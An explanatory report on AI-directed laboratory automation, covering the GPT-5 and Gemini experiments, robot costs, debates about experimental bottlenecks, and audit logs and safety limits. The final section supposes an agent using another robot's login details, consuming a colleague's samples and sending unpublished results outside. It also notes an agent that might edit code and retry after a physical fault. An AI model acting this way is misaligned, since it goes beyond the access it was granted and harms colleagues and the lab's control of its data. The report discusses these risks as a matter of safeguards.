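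The record $422 result also came from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates the robots used, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in a plate. The earlier recipe showed a similar drop, from 2.39 to about 0.25. Another of GPT-5's mixtures cost slightly more, at $430 per gram in tubes, but produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, so it would be a better choice for a laboratory that uses robots.

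GPT-5's contribution to the progress is hard to isolate. The largest jump came in round 3, when the model gained access to new tools and the rival recipe, and the staff improved two ingredients. Smith and colleagues did not report a comparison with Bayesian optimisation or human experts using the same number of plates. They also compared their costs with published figures for the earlier recipe, which another laboratory had measured with its own cell extract.

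### What GPT-5 noticed and what people did

GPT-5 wrote notebook entries about the results of each round. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty called seeing one for the first time "the really wild moment". Early entries recorded that copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40 percent. Ginkgo's staff investigated and found that some stock solutions were difficult to dispense or formed solid particles. After they diluted some solutions and reformulated others, the typical variation fell to 17 percent.

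In this case GPT-5 detected a problem in the data, and people found the physical cause. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. Before it had seen the paper by Olsen and colleagues, it suggested some of the ingredients they had found important.

Some of GPT-5's conclusions were less secure. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine, a small molecule that binds to DNA and RNA, produced a median of 0.253 grams per litre, while those without it produced 0.131. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already promising. A fairer test would use the same recipe with and without spermidine in randomly placed wells. Smith and colleagues considered the model's explanations plausible but said further experiments were needed to test them.

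In the first three rounds, another language model, in the role of a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so the scores did not clearly predict which designs would work.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the amount of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it incorrectly converted nanolitres to microlitres, and the wells contained only two sugars. The 0.4 percent error rate is impressive, but it excludes designs that failed the automatic checks. The team expected some designs to fail, so it asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed.

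Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, made the cell extract, purified the reference protein, prepared the stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the system remotely. GPT-5 chose the mixtures within limits the staff had set. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people were needed to improve the protocols and handle the reagents, and that the results covered one protein and one kind of cell extract. When the team tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

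### Language-model agents on an Opentrons robot

A smaller study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used both language models and Bayesian optimisation. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes work on recovering valuable metals from waste water and old magnets by adding cheap chemicals that make one metal form solid particles while the others stay dissolved. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the literature, chose a target metal, proposed a method and wrote a Python script for 96 experiments on an Opentrons robot.

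The first material was salty water from oil and gas wells in Oklahoma. The agents chose magnesium as the target because the water contained so much of it, although some other metals were worth more per atom. They planned eight conditions with 12 copies of each. A single round produced magnesium hydroxide that was 99.4 percent pure and recovered 86 percent of the magnesium. The researchers then got similar results with a thousand times as much liquid, a useful check that most studies of this kind omit.

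Samarium-cobalt magnets were harder. The first 96 experiments raised samarium from 22 percent of the metal in the solution to as much as 85 percent of the metal in the solid. Bayesian optimisation then helped choose a second set of 96. The purity needed to rank in the top 15 percent of experiments rose from about 40 percent in the first round to 89 percent in the second. That is a large improvement from one update, but the second round also focused on a narrower range of conditions, so more of its experiments should have done well.

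With neodymium magnets, the first round removed nearly all the iron and gave rare-earth salts more than 99 percent pure. The researchers skipped Bayesian optimisation and asked the planning agent to separate neodymium from praseodymium, its neighbour in the periodic table, which it did modestly in one round. Each of the three materials needed one or two rounds, so the study gives little evidence of how the agents would perform in a long search where early ideas fail. The researchers warned that a bad first hypothesis could confine the agents to a poor set of conditions.

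The experiments took about three days, and people did much of the work between the machines. They carried the samples back and forth between the robot and a centrifuge to wash them repeatedly, then took the plate to the instrument that measured the metals. They also reviewed the agents' plans and code. They had to add the location of the trash bin to one script, which suggests that the robot was a Flex, since the OT-2's bin is in a fixed position. They corrected the maximum concentration of one chemical and told the agents to keep volumes above 5 microlitres for precision.

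## Deciding whether to buy a robot, and which kind of automation

People still did much of the work in all these experiments, so a laboratory that buys a robot saves only part of its staff's time. Whether the time saved is worth the price depends mostly on how often the laboratory repeats the same protocol.

Opentrons sells the Flex in bundles, each with the hardware for one kind of work. In June 2026, Opentrons' *Workstations* listed starting prices of $45,000 for the PCR bundle, $48,000 for extracting DNA, $57,500 for proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and $96,250 for preparing large batches of DNA for sequencing. Opentrons has also advertised configurations from $26,400, on a page that lists a sequencing bundle at $55,100. That bundle cost $59,500 by June 2026, so the entry price may have risen too.

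The robot comes with a one-year warranty, and Opentrons requires buyers to pay for on-site installation. On the company's April 2025 service list, installation costs $5,500, a day of on-site training costs $11,000, and a maintenance or repair visit costs $8,500.

### How long a Flex takes to pay for itself

The payback time is the purchase cost divided by the net saving per year:

payback in years = (robot + installation) / (value of hours saved per year − yearly upkeep)

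If an hour of a technician's time costs $45 and the laboratory works 46 weeks a year, saving 6 hours a week is worth $12,420 a year, and saving 15 hours a week is worth $31,050. A maintenance visit every second year costs an average of $4,250 a year.

| Configuration | Robot and installation | Payback at 6 hours a week | Payback at 15 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level Flex, at the older price | $31,900 | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |
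| PCR bundle | $50,500 | 6.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Proteomics bundle | $63,000 | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Large-batch sequencing bundle | $101,750 | 12.5 years | 3.8 years |

The hours saved matter more than the price of the robot. Adding 80 hours of programming to the PCR bundle costs $3,600 and lengthens the slower payback period by only about five months. Yearly maintenance visits instead of one every two years would more than double that payback period, to about 13 years, because upkeep would use up two-thirds of the saving.

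The protein assay alone would be a poor reason to buy the robot. At 15 seconds per addition, a scientist can pipette the samples and references in 24 minutes and add the dye with an eight-tip pipette in three more. If loading the robot takes ten minutes, it saves her 17 minutes per plate. To recover the price of the proteomics bundle in three years, the robot has to save about 12 hours a week, which means running more than 40 plates, or roughly 1,700 samples, each week. A sequencing or proteomics protocol with hours of washing is a much better reason to buy it, because if the robot saves three hours per plate, four plates a week are enough to recover the price in the same time.

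Wages also make a large difference. If the bench work is done by a graduate student who costs $25 an hour, saving 6 hours a week would take 19 years to pay back the PCR bundle. This is probably part of why university labs still pipette by hand.

### What the payback sum leaves out

The calculation counts every saved hour as money saved, but the laboratory still pays the technician, so it gains only if she does something useful with the time. The calculation also leaves out experiments that nobody would do by hand. A drug screen with 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations each needs 80,000 wells, and no laboratory would choose between a robot and a technician for that by comparing hourly wages.

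Failed runs can count for or against buying a robot. Suppose each sequencing plate holds $2,000 of reagents and the laboratory runs four a week. If a person ruins one plate in 50 and the robot ruins one in 100, the robot saves about $3,700 a year in reagents, nearly enough to cover its upkeep. If those rates are reversed, the laboratory loses the same amount. Reproducibility is harder to price. A robot that pipettes the same way every time may save a researcher elsewhere from spending three months failing to repeat a result, but that saving doesn't appear in the budget of the laboratory that bought the robot.

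The biggest omission is idle time. Spread over five years, the proteomics bundle costs about $16,850 a year, including upkeep. That is $34 an hour if the robot runs 500 hours a year, which is less than the technician costs, but $337 an hour if it runs only 50.

Consumables such as tips also add to the bill. Promega's *Selecting Lab Automation Instruments*, a buyer's guide from a company that sells laboratory kits, estimates that reusing tips can save up to $40 to $50 per run. At four runs a week, saving $50 per run comes to $9,200 a year, more than the cost of a maintenance visit, but reusing a tip in the wrong step can contaminate samples. The guide also advises checking air vents, electrical outlets and, for larger systems, floor strength. Many laboratories buy two small machines instead of one large one so they can keep working when one breaks down.

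### The cost of preparing a protocol

*Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026) draws on the views of sixteen people in and around the field, many of whom run automation companies. The automation engineers among them said that most laboratory protocols could be automated, but that scientists don't repeat most of them often enough to justify the effort.

In his example, an engineer spends 40 hours setting up a moderately complex protocol, at $100 an hour. The $4,000 setup cost works out to 40 cents per run over 10,000 runs, but $80 per run over 50. Much research is closer to the second case, because scientists use each result to decide what to change in the next experiment. Opentrons itself charges more for this work, at $5,750 to develop a protocol remotely and $9,750 on site.

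The best economic argument for software such as OpentronsAI is that cheaper set-up would make many more protocols worth automating. If each run saves two hours of a technician's time, worth $90, a $4,000 set-up needs 45 runs to break even. Suppose instead that AI writes the code, and an engineer spends an hour reviewing it and ten hours testing it at the robot. The set-up then costs $1,100 and breaks even after 13 runs. Testing would now make up about nine-tenths of the cost. Even perfect code would reduce that cost only slightly further, because much of the engineer's work is trial and error with real liquids.

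### Procedures that another company has already tested

The agreements with BD and MilliporeSigma spread the cost of developing and testing a protocol over many laboratories. If that cost were $100,000 and 200 laboratories used the protocol, each one's share would be $500.

MilliporeSigma planned to take orders from mid-2025 for a custom Flex workstation and matching assay kits. It planned to start with protocols for protein preparation, molecular biology and cell biology, and add more during the agreement. BD's project also requires new hardware. Its Rhapsody system captures individual cells so that scientists can measure gene activity in each one, sometimes across a million cells. In October 2025, BD said it would develop a module that lets a robot capture the cells and prepare their genetic material for sequencing.

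A tested protocol saves the buyer the set-up cost and comes with an expected result, so a laboratory can tell on the first day whether its robot is working properly. If a run fails, the kit maker and the robot maker can compare it with their own data, because both have tested the same combination. This matters most for samples that can't be replaced, such as a patient's tumour cells. The buyer should still run a pilot, because a protocol that works on the companies' test samples may fail on blood or plant tissue.

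The arrangement also makes it harder for a laboratory to switch to another maker. Promega warns that methods do not transfer directly between makers' robots, so the laboratory would have to rebuild and recheck all of them. At Mahajan's rate, moving ten working protocols from a Flex to a rival machine might cost $40,000, nearly the price of another PCR bundle. Opentrons therefore has a good reason to want many tested protocols on its robots, even if it earns little from each.

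### Bench robots and high-end liquid handlers

The Flex's main rivals on price and function come from established makers such as the American-Swiss company Hamilton and the Swiss company Tecan. Mahajan gives a range of $40,000 to $100,000 for a Hamilton, much the same as for the Flex bundles, so the price gap is smaller than Opentrons' reputation suggests. Complete systems for demanding work can cost more. When Opentrons launched its proteomics workstation in February 2025, it described six-figure prices as common for that kind of automation.

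Some robots that cost more than the Flex have pipette channels that work independently. The Flex's eight-channel pipette draws up the same volume in every channel. Bringing 96 DNA samples to equal concentration requires adding a different amount of water to each, so the Flex has to use a single-channel pipette 96 times. A robot with independent channels can treat eight samples at once, each with its own volume.

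The high-end machines are also harder to learn. Mahajan says users define every container and tune a dozen or more settings for each liquid, and that Hamilton charges $3,500 to $5,000 for a training seminar. Opentrons' tools are easier for beginners, but that matters little to a laboratory that already employs a Hamilton programmer.

### Work cells

With both kinds of robot, someone has to carry the plates to the next instrument. In a work cell, a robotic arm or track moves them and orchestration software handles the scheduling. Automata builds benches with a robotic arm and a magnetic levitation transport system. Ginkgo sells carts that each hold an instrument and an arm, and a track connects the carts. The categories overlap, since HighRes's partnership with Opentrons puts the Flex alongside HighRes's configurable work cells.

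Work cells are expensive. According to TBPN Digest's *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026), a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Ginkgo won a $47 million contract to install 115 laboratory robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. That comes to about $410,000 each, presumably including software and installation. A laboratory could combine a Flex with a general-purpose arm, roughly as the Karlsruhe team did, for under $100,000, but its own staff would have to write the code to connect them.

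Connecting machines also creates more chances for failure. If each of five instruments completes 99 percent of its jobs, the whole chain completes 95 percent, so one night in twenty ends with a stopped run. With ten instruments, almost one night in ten does. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how Berkeley's A-Lab, an automated laboratory for new materials, handles a fault at night. A sleeping graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

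### Laboratories that run experiments for others

A scientist can also send her samples or designs to a central laboratory instead of buying a robot. Adaptyv, in Lausanne, tests proteins that its customers or their AI agents have designed. Ginkgo runs Nebula, an automated laboratory in Boston. Medra, in San Francisco, is building what it expects to be one of the largest autonomous laboratories in the United States.

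Sharing robots among customers is economically attractive in theory, because each robot sits idle less and a laboratory with enough orders can make its own enzymes instead of buying them in small tubes. Transcriptic, an early attempt founded in 2012, let customers specify experiments through a website. It became Strateos after a merger, but Mahajan says it folded in 2023.

The robots were probably not the main problem, because the engineers Mahajan spoke to saw little difference between those machines and today's. One former customer recalled having to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to Transcriptic, pay to have it moved into suitable tubes and then design the rest of the process. By then, he could have done the experiment himself just as easily. Another, working remotely, found it hard to tell his own errors from Transcriptic's. Plasmidsaurus avoided these problems by concentrating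 on one service, sequencing plasmid DNA that customers send by post. An academic laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay said Plasmidsaurus had completely replaced their university's own sequencing service because it was cheaper and faster.

Central laboratories therefore seem to suit standard tests best, at least for now. Another advantage of Adaptyv is that customers can send a protein design as a file, without mailing anything.

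### Robots that operate ordinary instruments

A general-purpose robot could use the centrifuges, incubators and hand pipettes that laboratories already own. The arm is fairly cheap. The UR5, a common model from Universal Robots, costs $25,000 to $35,000, reaches about 85 centimetres and lifts five kilograms. The hard part is getting it to handle objects designed for human hands.

Medra's robots are the best 2026 example in Mahajan's essay. At the company's office, he watched an arm take a sample out of a centrifuge, open the cap and transfer the contents to another vial. A Flex can't do any of the steps that happen outside its deck. But this was a demonstration, and Mahajan doesn't give a success rate. An arm that spills one vial in 50 would still impress a visitor, but a lab couldn't use it on a hundred irreplaceable samples.

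Another start-up, Zeon Systems, hopes to make cheap robots more reliable by using cameras and AI to correct errors, such as a badly seated tip. In February 2026, Mahajan thought such error recovery was close. He thought it would be a long time before a robot could learn a whole protocol from a video of a student, partly because developers train robot models on tasks quite unlike laboratory work. He said his view might be out of date within the year.

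The table compares all five approaches. Prices exclude staff and reagents.

| Approach | Cost | Flexibility | Throughput | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable bench robot (Opentrons) | $45,000 to $96,250 per bundle, plus installation | Easy to reprogram, but limited to its own deck | A few plates between reloads | A scientist who can adapt and test protocols |
| High-end liquid handler (Hamilton, Tecan) | About $40,000 to $100,000 for a Hamilton, more for complete systems | More control over channels and liquids | Higher, especially with different volumes in each well | A trained programmer |
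| Work cell (Automata, HighRes, Ginkgo's carts) | About $410,000 per robot in one Ginkgo contract | Many instruments, but changes take engineering time | Many plates, day and night | An automation team |
| Central laboratory (Adaptyv, Ginkgo, Medra) | A fee for each test or project | Limited to the services on offer | High, if the queue is short | Nobody to run robots, but someone to design and interpret |
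| General-purpose arm (Medra, Zeon) | $25,000 to $35,000 for a typical arm alone | Potentially the widest | Low, since one arm handles one object at a time | Robotics engineers, for now |

The scientist with 40 protein samples may spend the least by using none of these, since she can pipette the plate by hand in half an hour. If she had 40 such plates a week, a Flex would make sense. A company with thousands of samples a week and several instruments to connect should look at work cells. A scientist who needs one standard measurement a few times a year should send her samples to an outside lab.

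### What each company's investors paid for

Opentrons' $40 million was close to what three rivals raised over the preceding year, although the four companies sell quite different things.

| Company | Latest round | Lead investor | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opentrons | $40 million, October 2026 | Avego | Robots, modules, software and services |
| Automata | $45 million, January 2026 | Dimension | Work cells and the software that runs them |
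| Medra | $52 million, December 2025 | Human Capital | Experiments and drug discovery work by AI-programmed robots |
| Adaptyv | $40 million, 2026 | Highland Europe | Laboratory tests of designed proteins |

Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) reports that Medra has raised $63 million in total and has an agreement with Genentech on early drug discovery. Pulse 2.0's *Adaptyv Raises $40 Million Series A* reports that Adaptyv has more than 100 customers, including Roche and Novo Nordisk, and that Anthropic's model Claude has designed proteins and sent them to its laboratory for testing. Adaptyv plans to double its staff in Lausanne and open a laboratory in London.

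Opentrons' customers pay for their robots, so the company can spend its funding on software and new products. Adaptyv and Medra have to use some of theirs to equip their own laboratories, but they keep the robots and earn money from every test. They can also introduce a new AI model in one place, while Opentrons has to make it work in thousands of laboratories with different plates, ways of working and computer networks.

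Automata's funding round may matter most to Opentrons because Danaher took part. Danaher, whose companies include Beckman Coulter Life Sciences, a maker of liquid-handling robots, also formed a partnership with Automata. Danaher's companies plan to integrate Automata's software with their instruments, which would give Automata a route to customers comparable to the one Opentrons has through its own robots.

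A company that uses robots for drug production raised more than Opentrons' $40 million. Deutscher (2026) reported that round in *Multiply Labs raises $75M to optimize pharmaceutical manufacturing with robots*, three weeks before Opentrons announced its own. Manufacturing suits Mahajan's arithmetic well because a factory repeats the same process.

### The case that physical experiments are the bottleneck

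Atwood bases his case for Opentrons' AI plans on the company's claim that experiments are now the bottleneck in drug discovery. When Opentrons announced his promotion, he said turning predictions into medicines would still take "physical experiments — millions of them". A week later he predicted that closed loops running across thousands of laboratories would shorten discovery "from years to weeks".

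The argument is strongest for problems where only an experiment can show whether an answer is right. Software can run a computer program or check a proof in seconds. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment is hard partly because the answer is hard to verify. If a laboratory gets ten times as many good ideas but tests the same number as before, nine-tenths of them are of no use until it can test more. Each test also supplies data for the next round, so slow testing delays learning.

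DNA sequencing offers a precedent. Sequencing machines became cheaper, but the manual work around them did not. Brennan-Badal, Opentrons' former chief executive, said in GEN's *Celebrating National Robotics Week* that preparing samples had come to cost more than sequencing them. He was selling robots for that job, but the mechanism is sound. When one step becomes cheap, the next most expensive one limits the work, and AI has made it very cheap to propose candidates.

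Companies are also paying for tests of AI-designed molecules. Adaptyv says its throughput rose more than fivefold in a year. That shows demand for physical experiments, though fivefold growth is easier from a small base.

### The practitioners' case against it

People who work with these machines have several reasons to doubt that faster execution would speed up biology as much as Atwood expects. Mahajan found unused liquid handlers in well-funded start-ups. He says most experiments change too often to be worth the set-up, and that even with a fast robot, someone still has to carry the plate to the incubator.

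The laboratory manager who commented on his essay went further. By that person's rule of thumb, success in the laboratory is 80 percent preparation, 15 percent documentation and only 5 percent execution. If execution really took 5 percent of the time, a robot that did it instantly would make the whole project only about 5 percent faster. The percentages are a saying and not a time log, but the calculation applies to any project:

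speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the robot affects and s is how many times faster it does that part. If p is one half, even an infinitely fast robot only doubles the overall speed. Shortening a two-year project to four weeks means making it 26 times faster, so everything the machines and software cannot speed up has to fit into those four weeks, under 4 percent of the original time. Atwood's forecast could come true for a fast chemical assay, but it is very hard to believe for anything with slow-growing cells or live animals.

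AI could change these proportions without any robot. The same manager had used an AI agent for two weeks to write protocols and keep the laboratory journal, and estimated getting two to three times as much done per week. If such tools cut preparation and documentation time by four fifths, execution would rise from 5 percent of the total to about 21 percent. Atwood may therefore be early rather than wrong, since his robots will become more valuable if AI removes the other delays.

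A pipetting robot also can't do many lab procedures. *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail* (2026), an essay by a former bench scientist, describes the author's doctoral work. Robots can now do the cloning and protein production, but the author also froze samples under high pressure, crossed plants and examined them under a microscope, and once had to crack a coconut. Researchers do each of these tasks too rarely for anyone to build a machine for it.

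The most serious objection is that testing more candidates may be the wrong aim. Mahajan draws on a 2022 article by Jack Scannell and colleagues about predictive validity, which is how closely a test's results match what happens in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. They argue that raising the correlation by 0.1 can do more good than screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

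To see how this can happen, suppose the candidates' true quality and test scores both follow bell curves, and the laboratory picks the highest scorer.

| Candidates tested | Correlation of the test with true quality | Average quality of the pick, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |

The slightly better test helps as much as nine thousand extra experiments. In this model a hundredfold increase would do better still, at 2.19, so the strength of Scannell's claim depends on the measure of success. His historical example is striking, though. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and discovered the sulfonamide antibiotics. Seventy years later GSK ran 67 screening campaigns, with up to 500,000 compounds each, against isolated bacterial proteins and found nothing worth testing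 in patients.

Even a good candidate then faces clinical trials, which account for much of the cost of a drug and which a pipetting robot does not shorten. One reader of Mahajan's essay gave a hypothetical example in which automation cuts the laboratory costs of a new antibiotic from $200 million to $50 million. If the trials still cost $2 billion, the total falls by only 7 percent.

Robots can still be useful, and Mahajan thinks so too. Cheap experiments would let companies run panels of drugs with known effects through their tests to find out which tests predict anything. Hardly anyone does this now, because it is tedious and produces neither a patent nor a publication. Checking tests this way may be a better use of a Flex than testing ten times as many new molecules.

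### Evidence that could settle the dispute

How much laboratories use their robots is the most direct evidence of whether execution is the bottleneck, but it is also the least available. If execution is the bottleneck, the robots should be busy, with people queuing to use them. Mahajan's account of idle machines suggests otherwise, but it is one visitor's impression of a few American start-ups. Opentrons could help by publishing the median number of hours its robots run each week. An average would be less useful, because a few machines running day and night could raise it even if thousands were never switched on.

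Repeat purchases are better documented. A second order suggests that the first machine was useful, whereas a first order may come from curiosity or a spare grant. Automata attributes its growth to repeat deployments and counts five leading pharmaceutical companies among its customers, but it gives no numbers. Chowdhry, in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*, describes a clearer case. The drug company Novo had used Ginkgo as an outside research partner and then decided to buy an automated laboratory from it for its own site near Boston. Because Novo already knew Ginkgo's work, its decision is good evidence that the robots are useful to a large company. The decision also goes against Mahajan's prediction that laboratories will eventually send most of their experiments elsewhere.

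Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $20 million, down 48 percent from a year earlier, even though it runs some of the best-known AI experiments in biology. The company attributed the fall mainly to cutting back programmes during a restructuring, so the drop is weak evidence about demand for its robots.

The fairest test of Atwood's claim would be to measure the time from idea to result. GPT-5's rounds at Ginkgo took about a month each, even with a large automated laboratory. Nobody has published a comparison of similar projects with and without robots that records how long each step took.

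A laboratory can collect this evidence itself before it spends $50,000. It can write down, for each of its last ten experiments, when someone had the idea, when the reagents arrived, when the pipetting started and ended, and when somebody understood the result. If a typical experiment took 30 days, with 12 spent waiting for deliveries, 10 growing cells, 6 on analysis and 2 on pipetting, a pipetting robot would save at most two days, and ordering the reagents earlier might save more.

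## Safety, records and responsibility when AI directs laboratory work

Responsibility for an experiment is clear when one scientist designs, loads and starts it, but harder to assign when a language model writes the protocol and an agent starts the run. Faulty instructions can ruin samples or damage equipment, an agent can do something nobody authorised, and a person can deliberately use the equipment to cause harm. These risks need different safeguards.

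### Preventing accidents and ruined samples

The Flex's hardware protects the robot better than it protects the samples. The robot detects crashes by comparing how far each motor should have moved with how far it actually moved. In Opentrons' example, a motor that should turn twice turns only once because something blocks it, so the robot reports an error and prompts the user to recalibrate. By then, the crash may already have tipped over the plate. This check also can't detect a mistaken command to add 200 microlitres of reagent instead of 20, because nothing blocks the motors.

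Agents that run several instruments need limits on all of them. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a specification for setting these limits, which the company opened to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Each device gets a driver, software that translates between a computer and the machine. The owner describes the machine in ordinary language, including facts that its code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver produces a reference file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on an arm's speed and angles as examples. Because the limits depend on the owner's description, if the owner forgets to mention a shelf above the arm, the agent may lack that information.

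The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and that a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, will have to assess them. The Flex's motor check is a simple comparison, so the change matters more for a future robot that relies on a trained vision model to avoid hitting someone's hand.

The next check after the hardware limits is approval by a person, ideally once the protocol has passed a simulation. This works well for one protocol a day. But if an agent proposes 30 overnight and each takes ten minutes to read, the reviewer needs five hours and will probably start approving protocols after only skimming them. She could instead approve a set of limits once, covering the reagents, the plates and the largest permitted volumes, and have ordinary software reject anything outside them. Ginkgo's staff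 did something similar when they set limits on the mixtures GPT-5 could choose.

The laboratory should also decide who can restart a run after an error. Anthropic reports that Genentech's researchers tested the hardware standard on another common protein assay, with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Some samples foamed and caused errors. The researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the fault was physical and that changing the software would not fix it. An agent free to edit the code and retry could have used up the samples before anyone noticed the foam.

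If a run goes wrong, someone can press the emergency stop button, and the Flex needs a working one attached at all times. Pressing it cancels the run as quickly as possible and prevents most motion, according to Opentrons' *Emergency Stop Pendant*. Opentrons recommends using it when there is an imminent risk of injury, damage or contamination, and after a collision. The robot will not work until the button is disengaged, so an agent should not be able to restart it while the button is down. But someone has to be close enough to press the button, and stopping halfway through a plate may ruin the samples.

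The last safeguard is a record of every action, which can help the laboratory find out why a plate was ruined before it loads another. For an AI-directed run, a useful record would include the request, the model and its version, the code, any later edits, the person who approved it and the commands the robot carried out. Without the original code, nobody could tell whether the model wrote 200 microlitres or a colleague later changed 20 to 200.

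### Opentrons' Compliance Ready Software

Some laboratories must by law keep reliable records. Opentrons (2026) announced Compliance Ready Software for these laboratories in May, with general release planned for August. The software gives each user of a Flex a separate account, limits what that user can do and keeps a signed log of who did what and when. Scientists still write protocols with the usual tools and manage runs in the Opentrons App.

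A laboratory activates the software on one robot at a time and cannot undo the activation. Activation permanently disables SSH, a way of logging in to the robot's computer from another machine, and Jupyter, a tool for running Python code through a web browser. People could otherwise use either one to operate the robot without going through the log. Opentrons promises in its brochure that even administrators cannot alter a log entry.

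The loss of these connections matters for AI work because researchers who build a closed loop often write their own software to control the robot, and some of it may stop working after activation. Since activation is permanent, a laboratory that does both regulated and exploratory work might be better off with a second Flex.

Set-up, activation and training cost $14,975, adding a third to the price of the $45,000 PCR bundle. With the wages and upkeep assumed earlier, that lengthens the payback period by about seven months if the robot saves 15 hours a week, and by nearly two years if it saves six. Opentrons puts the total cost of ownership at about a fifth of that of liquid handlers built for regulated work, but its announcement contains no calculation. Some Hamilton robots cost about the same as a Flex bundle, so Opentrons is probably comparing its robot with much larger systems.

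Opentrons also describes the product as the first of its kind for an "accessible benchtop liquid handling platform". That claim depends largely on the word "accessible", since Hamilton's *Does the Microlab Prep support 21 CFR Part 11?* describes a rival liquid handler with user roles and records of who created, last modified and last ran each protocol. Its run reports also keep a copy of the protocol as it was at the time of the run.

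### What the US rule on electronic records requires

Both companies refer to Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will accept electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. The main requirements in eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) cover both the software's features and the duties of the organisation that uses it. The table compares these requirements with what Opentrons supplies.

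| Requirement | Supplied by Opentrons | Left to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, meaning evidence that the system works accurately and reliably | The technical controls | Testing its own protocols on its own robot and documenting the results |
| Access for authorised people only | Separate accounts with different permissions | Deciding who gets which permissions and removing people who leave |
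| A time-stamped audit trail | A signed log of each run | Reviewing the log and keeping it for as long as the law requires |
| Suitable education, training and experience | Training, included in the price | Making sure that each person is qualified for the assigned task |
| Accountability for signatures | Records linked to the person who created or approved them | Writing policies and enforcing them |
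| Signatures that belong to one person | Unique login details | Checking each person's identity and certifying to the FDA that the signatures are binding |

The right-hand column shows why "ready" does not mean compliant. A laboratory could turn on every control and still break the rule if two technicians share a password or nobody tests the protocol. The robot stores the records locally, so the laboratory must also make sure they survive a disk failure. Opentrons acknowledges this division of responsibility on its product page: "Your SOPs and validation practices do the rest." SOPs, or standard operating procedures, are a laboratory's written instructions for routine work. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells similar software for its own instruments, also tells customers that they are ultimately responsible for compliance.

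Many laboratories don't have to follow the FDA's rule on electronic records. *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), guidance that remains on the agency's website, interprets the rule narrowly. The rule covers electronic records submitted to the agency, and records required by another FDA regulation if the organisation relies on the electronic version. A company that tests a drug's safety before applying for approval would probably have such records, but a university scientist who measures 40 protein samples for a journal article normally would not.

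Opentrons prominently advertises an audit trail, but FDA officials said in the guidance that they did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, validation, record retention and copying while they reconsidered the rule. They would still enforce the limits on access, the training requirement and the requirement for written policies that hold people accountable. A laboratory cannot buy those policies with a robot. Audit trails remain worth having because other regulations may separately require dated records that show earlier entries.

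Opentrons intends the software for research, preclinical studies and clinical trial laboratories. The company excludes work under good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines, so a drug maker could use the software to study a drug but not to manufacture it for patients.

An experiment can be flawed even if its log is perfect. If the dye reservoir contained buffer instead of dye, the log would still show an authorised user and the correct volume in every well.

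### Who answers for a run that AI wrote

Part 11 has no category for an AI agent. An electronic signature must belong to one individual and stand in for that person's handwritten signature, so an agent cannot sign. If an agent logged in with a scientist's password, the log would record its actions under her name, though she might never have seen them, and the laboratory would break the requirement that only the genuine owner use a signature.

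Part 11, as published in the eCFR, requires each signed record to state what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. A scientist could therefore sign to approve an AI-written protocol without presenting herself as its author. The laboratory should record the model's name and version beside her signature, although Part 11 does not specifically require this.

If a model writes the wrong volume, a technician approves the protocol and the robot ruins 40 patient samples, the laboratory has to answer to whoever supplied them. It might recover some of its loss from the software company, depending on the contract and local law, but Opentrons' warning to review OpentronsAI's protocols would probably weaken a claim against Opentrons. The laboratory would have a stronger claim against the robot's maker if a faulty pipette caused the loss.

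It would be unfair to put all the blame on a technician who had ten minutes to check a long protocol and no authority to delay it. Managers decide how many runs she has to approve and whether she knows the assay well enough to judge them. A sensible policy would name who is responsible for the experimental design, who checks the deck and which manager decides how much freedom the agent has.

### Restricting what an agent can do

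An AI agent can cause trouble without making a scientific mistake if it takes steps that might help with its task but that nobody has permitted. For example, an agent asked to improve an assay on one robot might find the login details for another robot on the same network, start a run there and use up a colleague's samples. It could also send unpublished results to an outside website for analysis.

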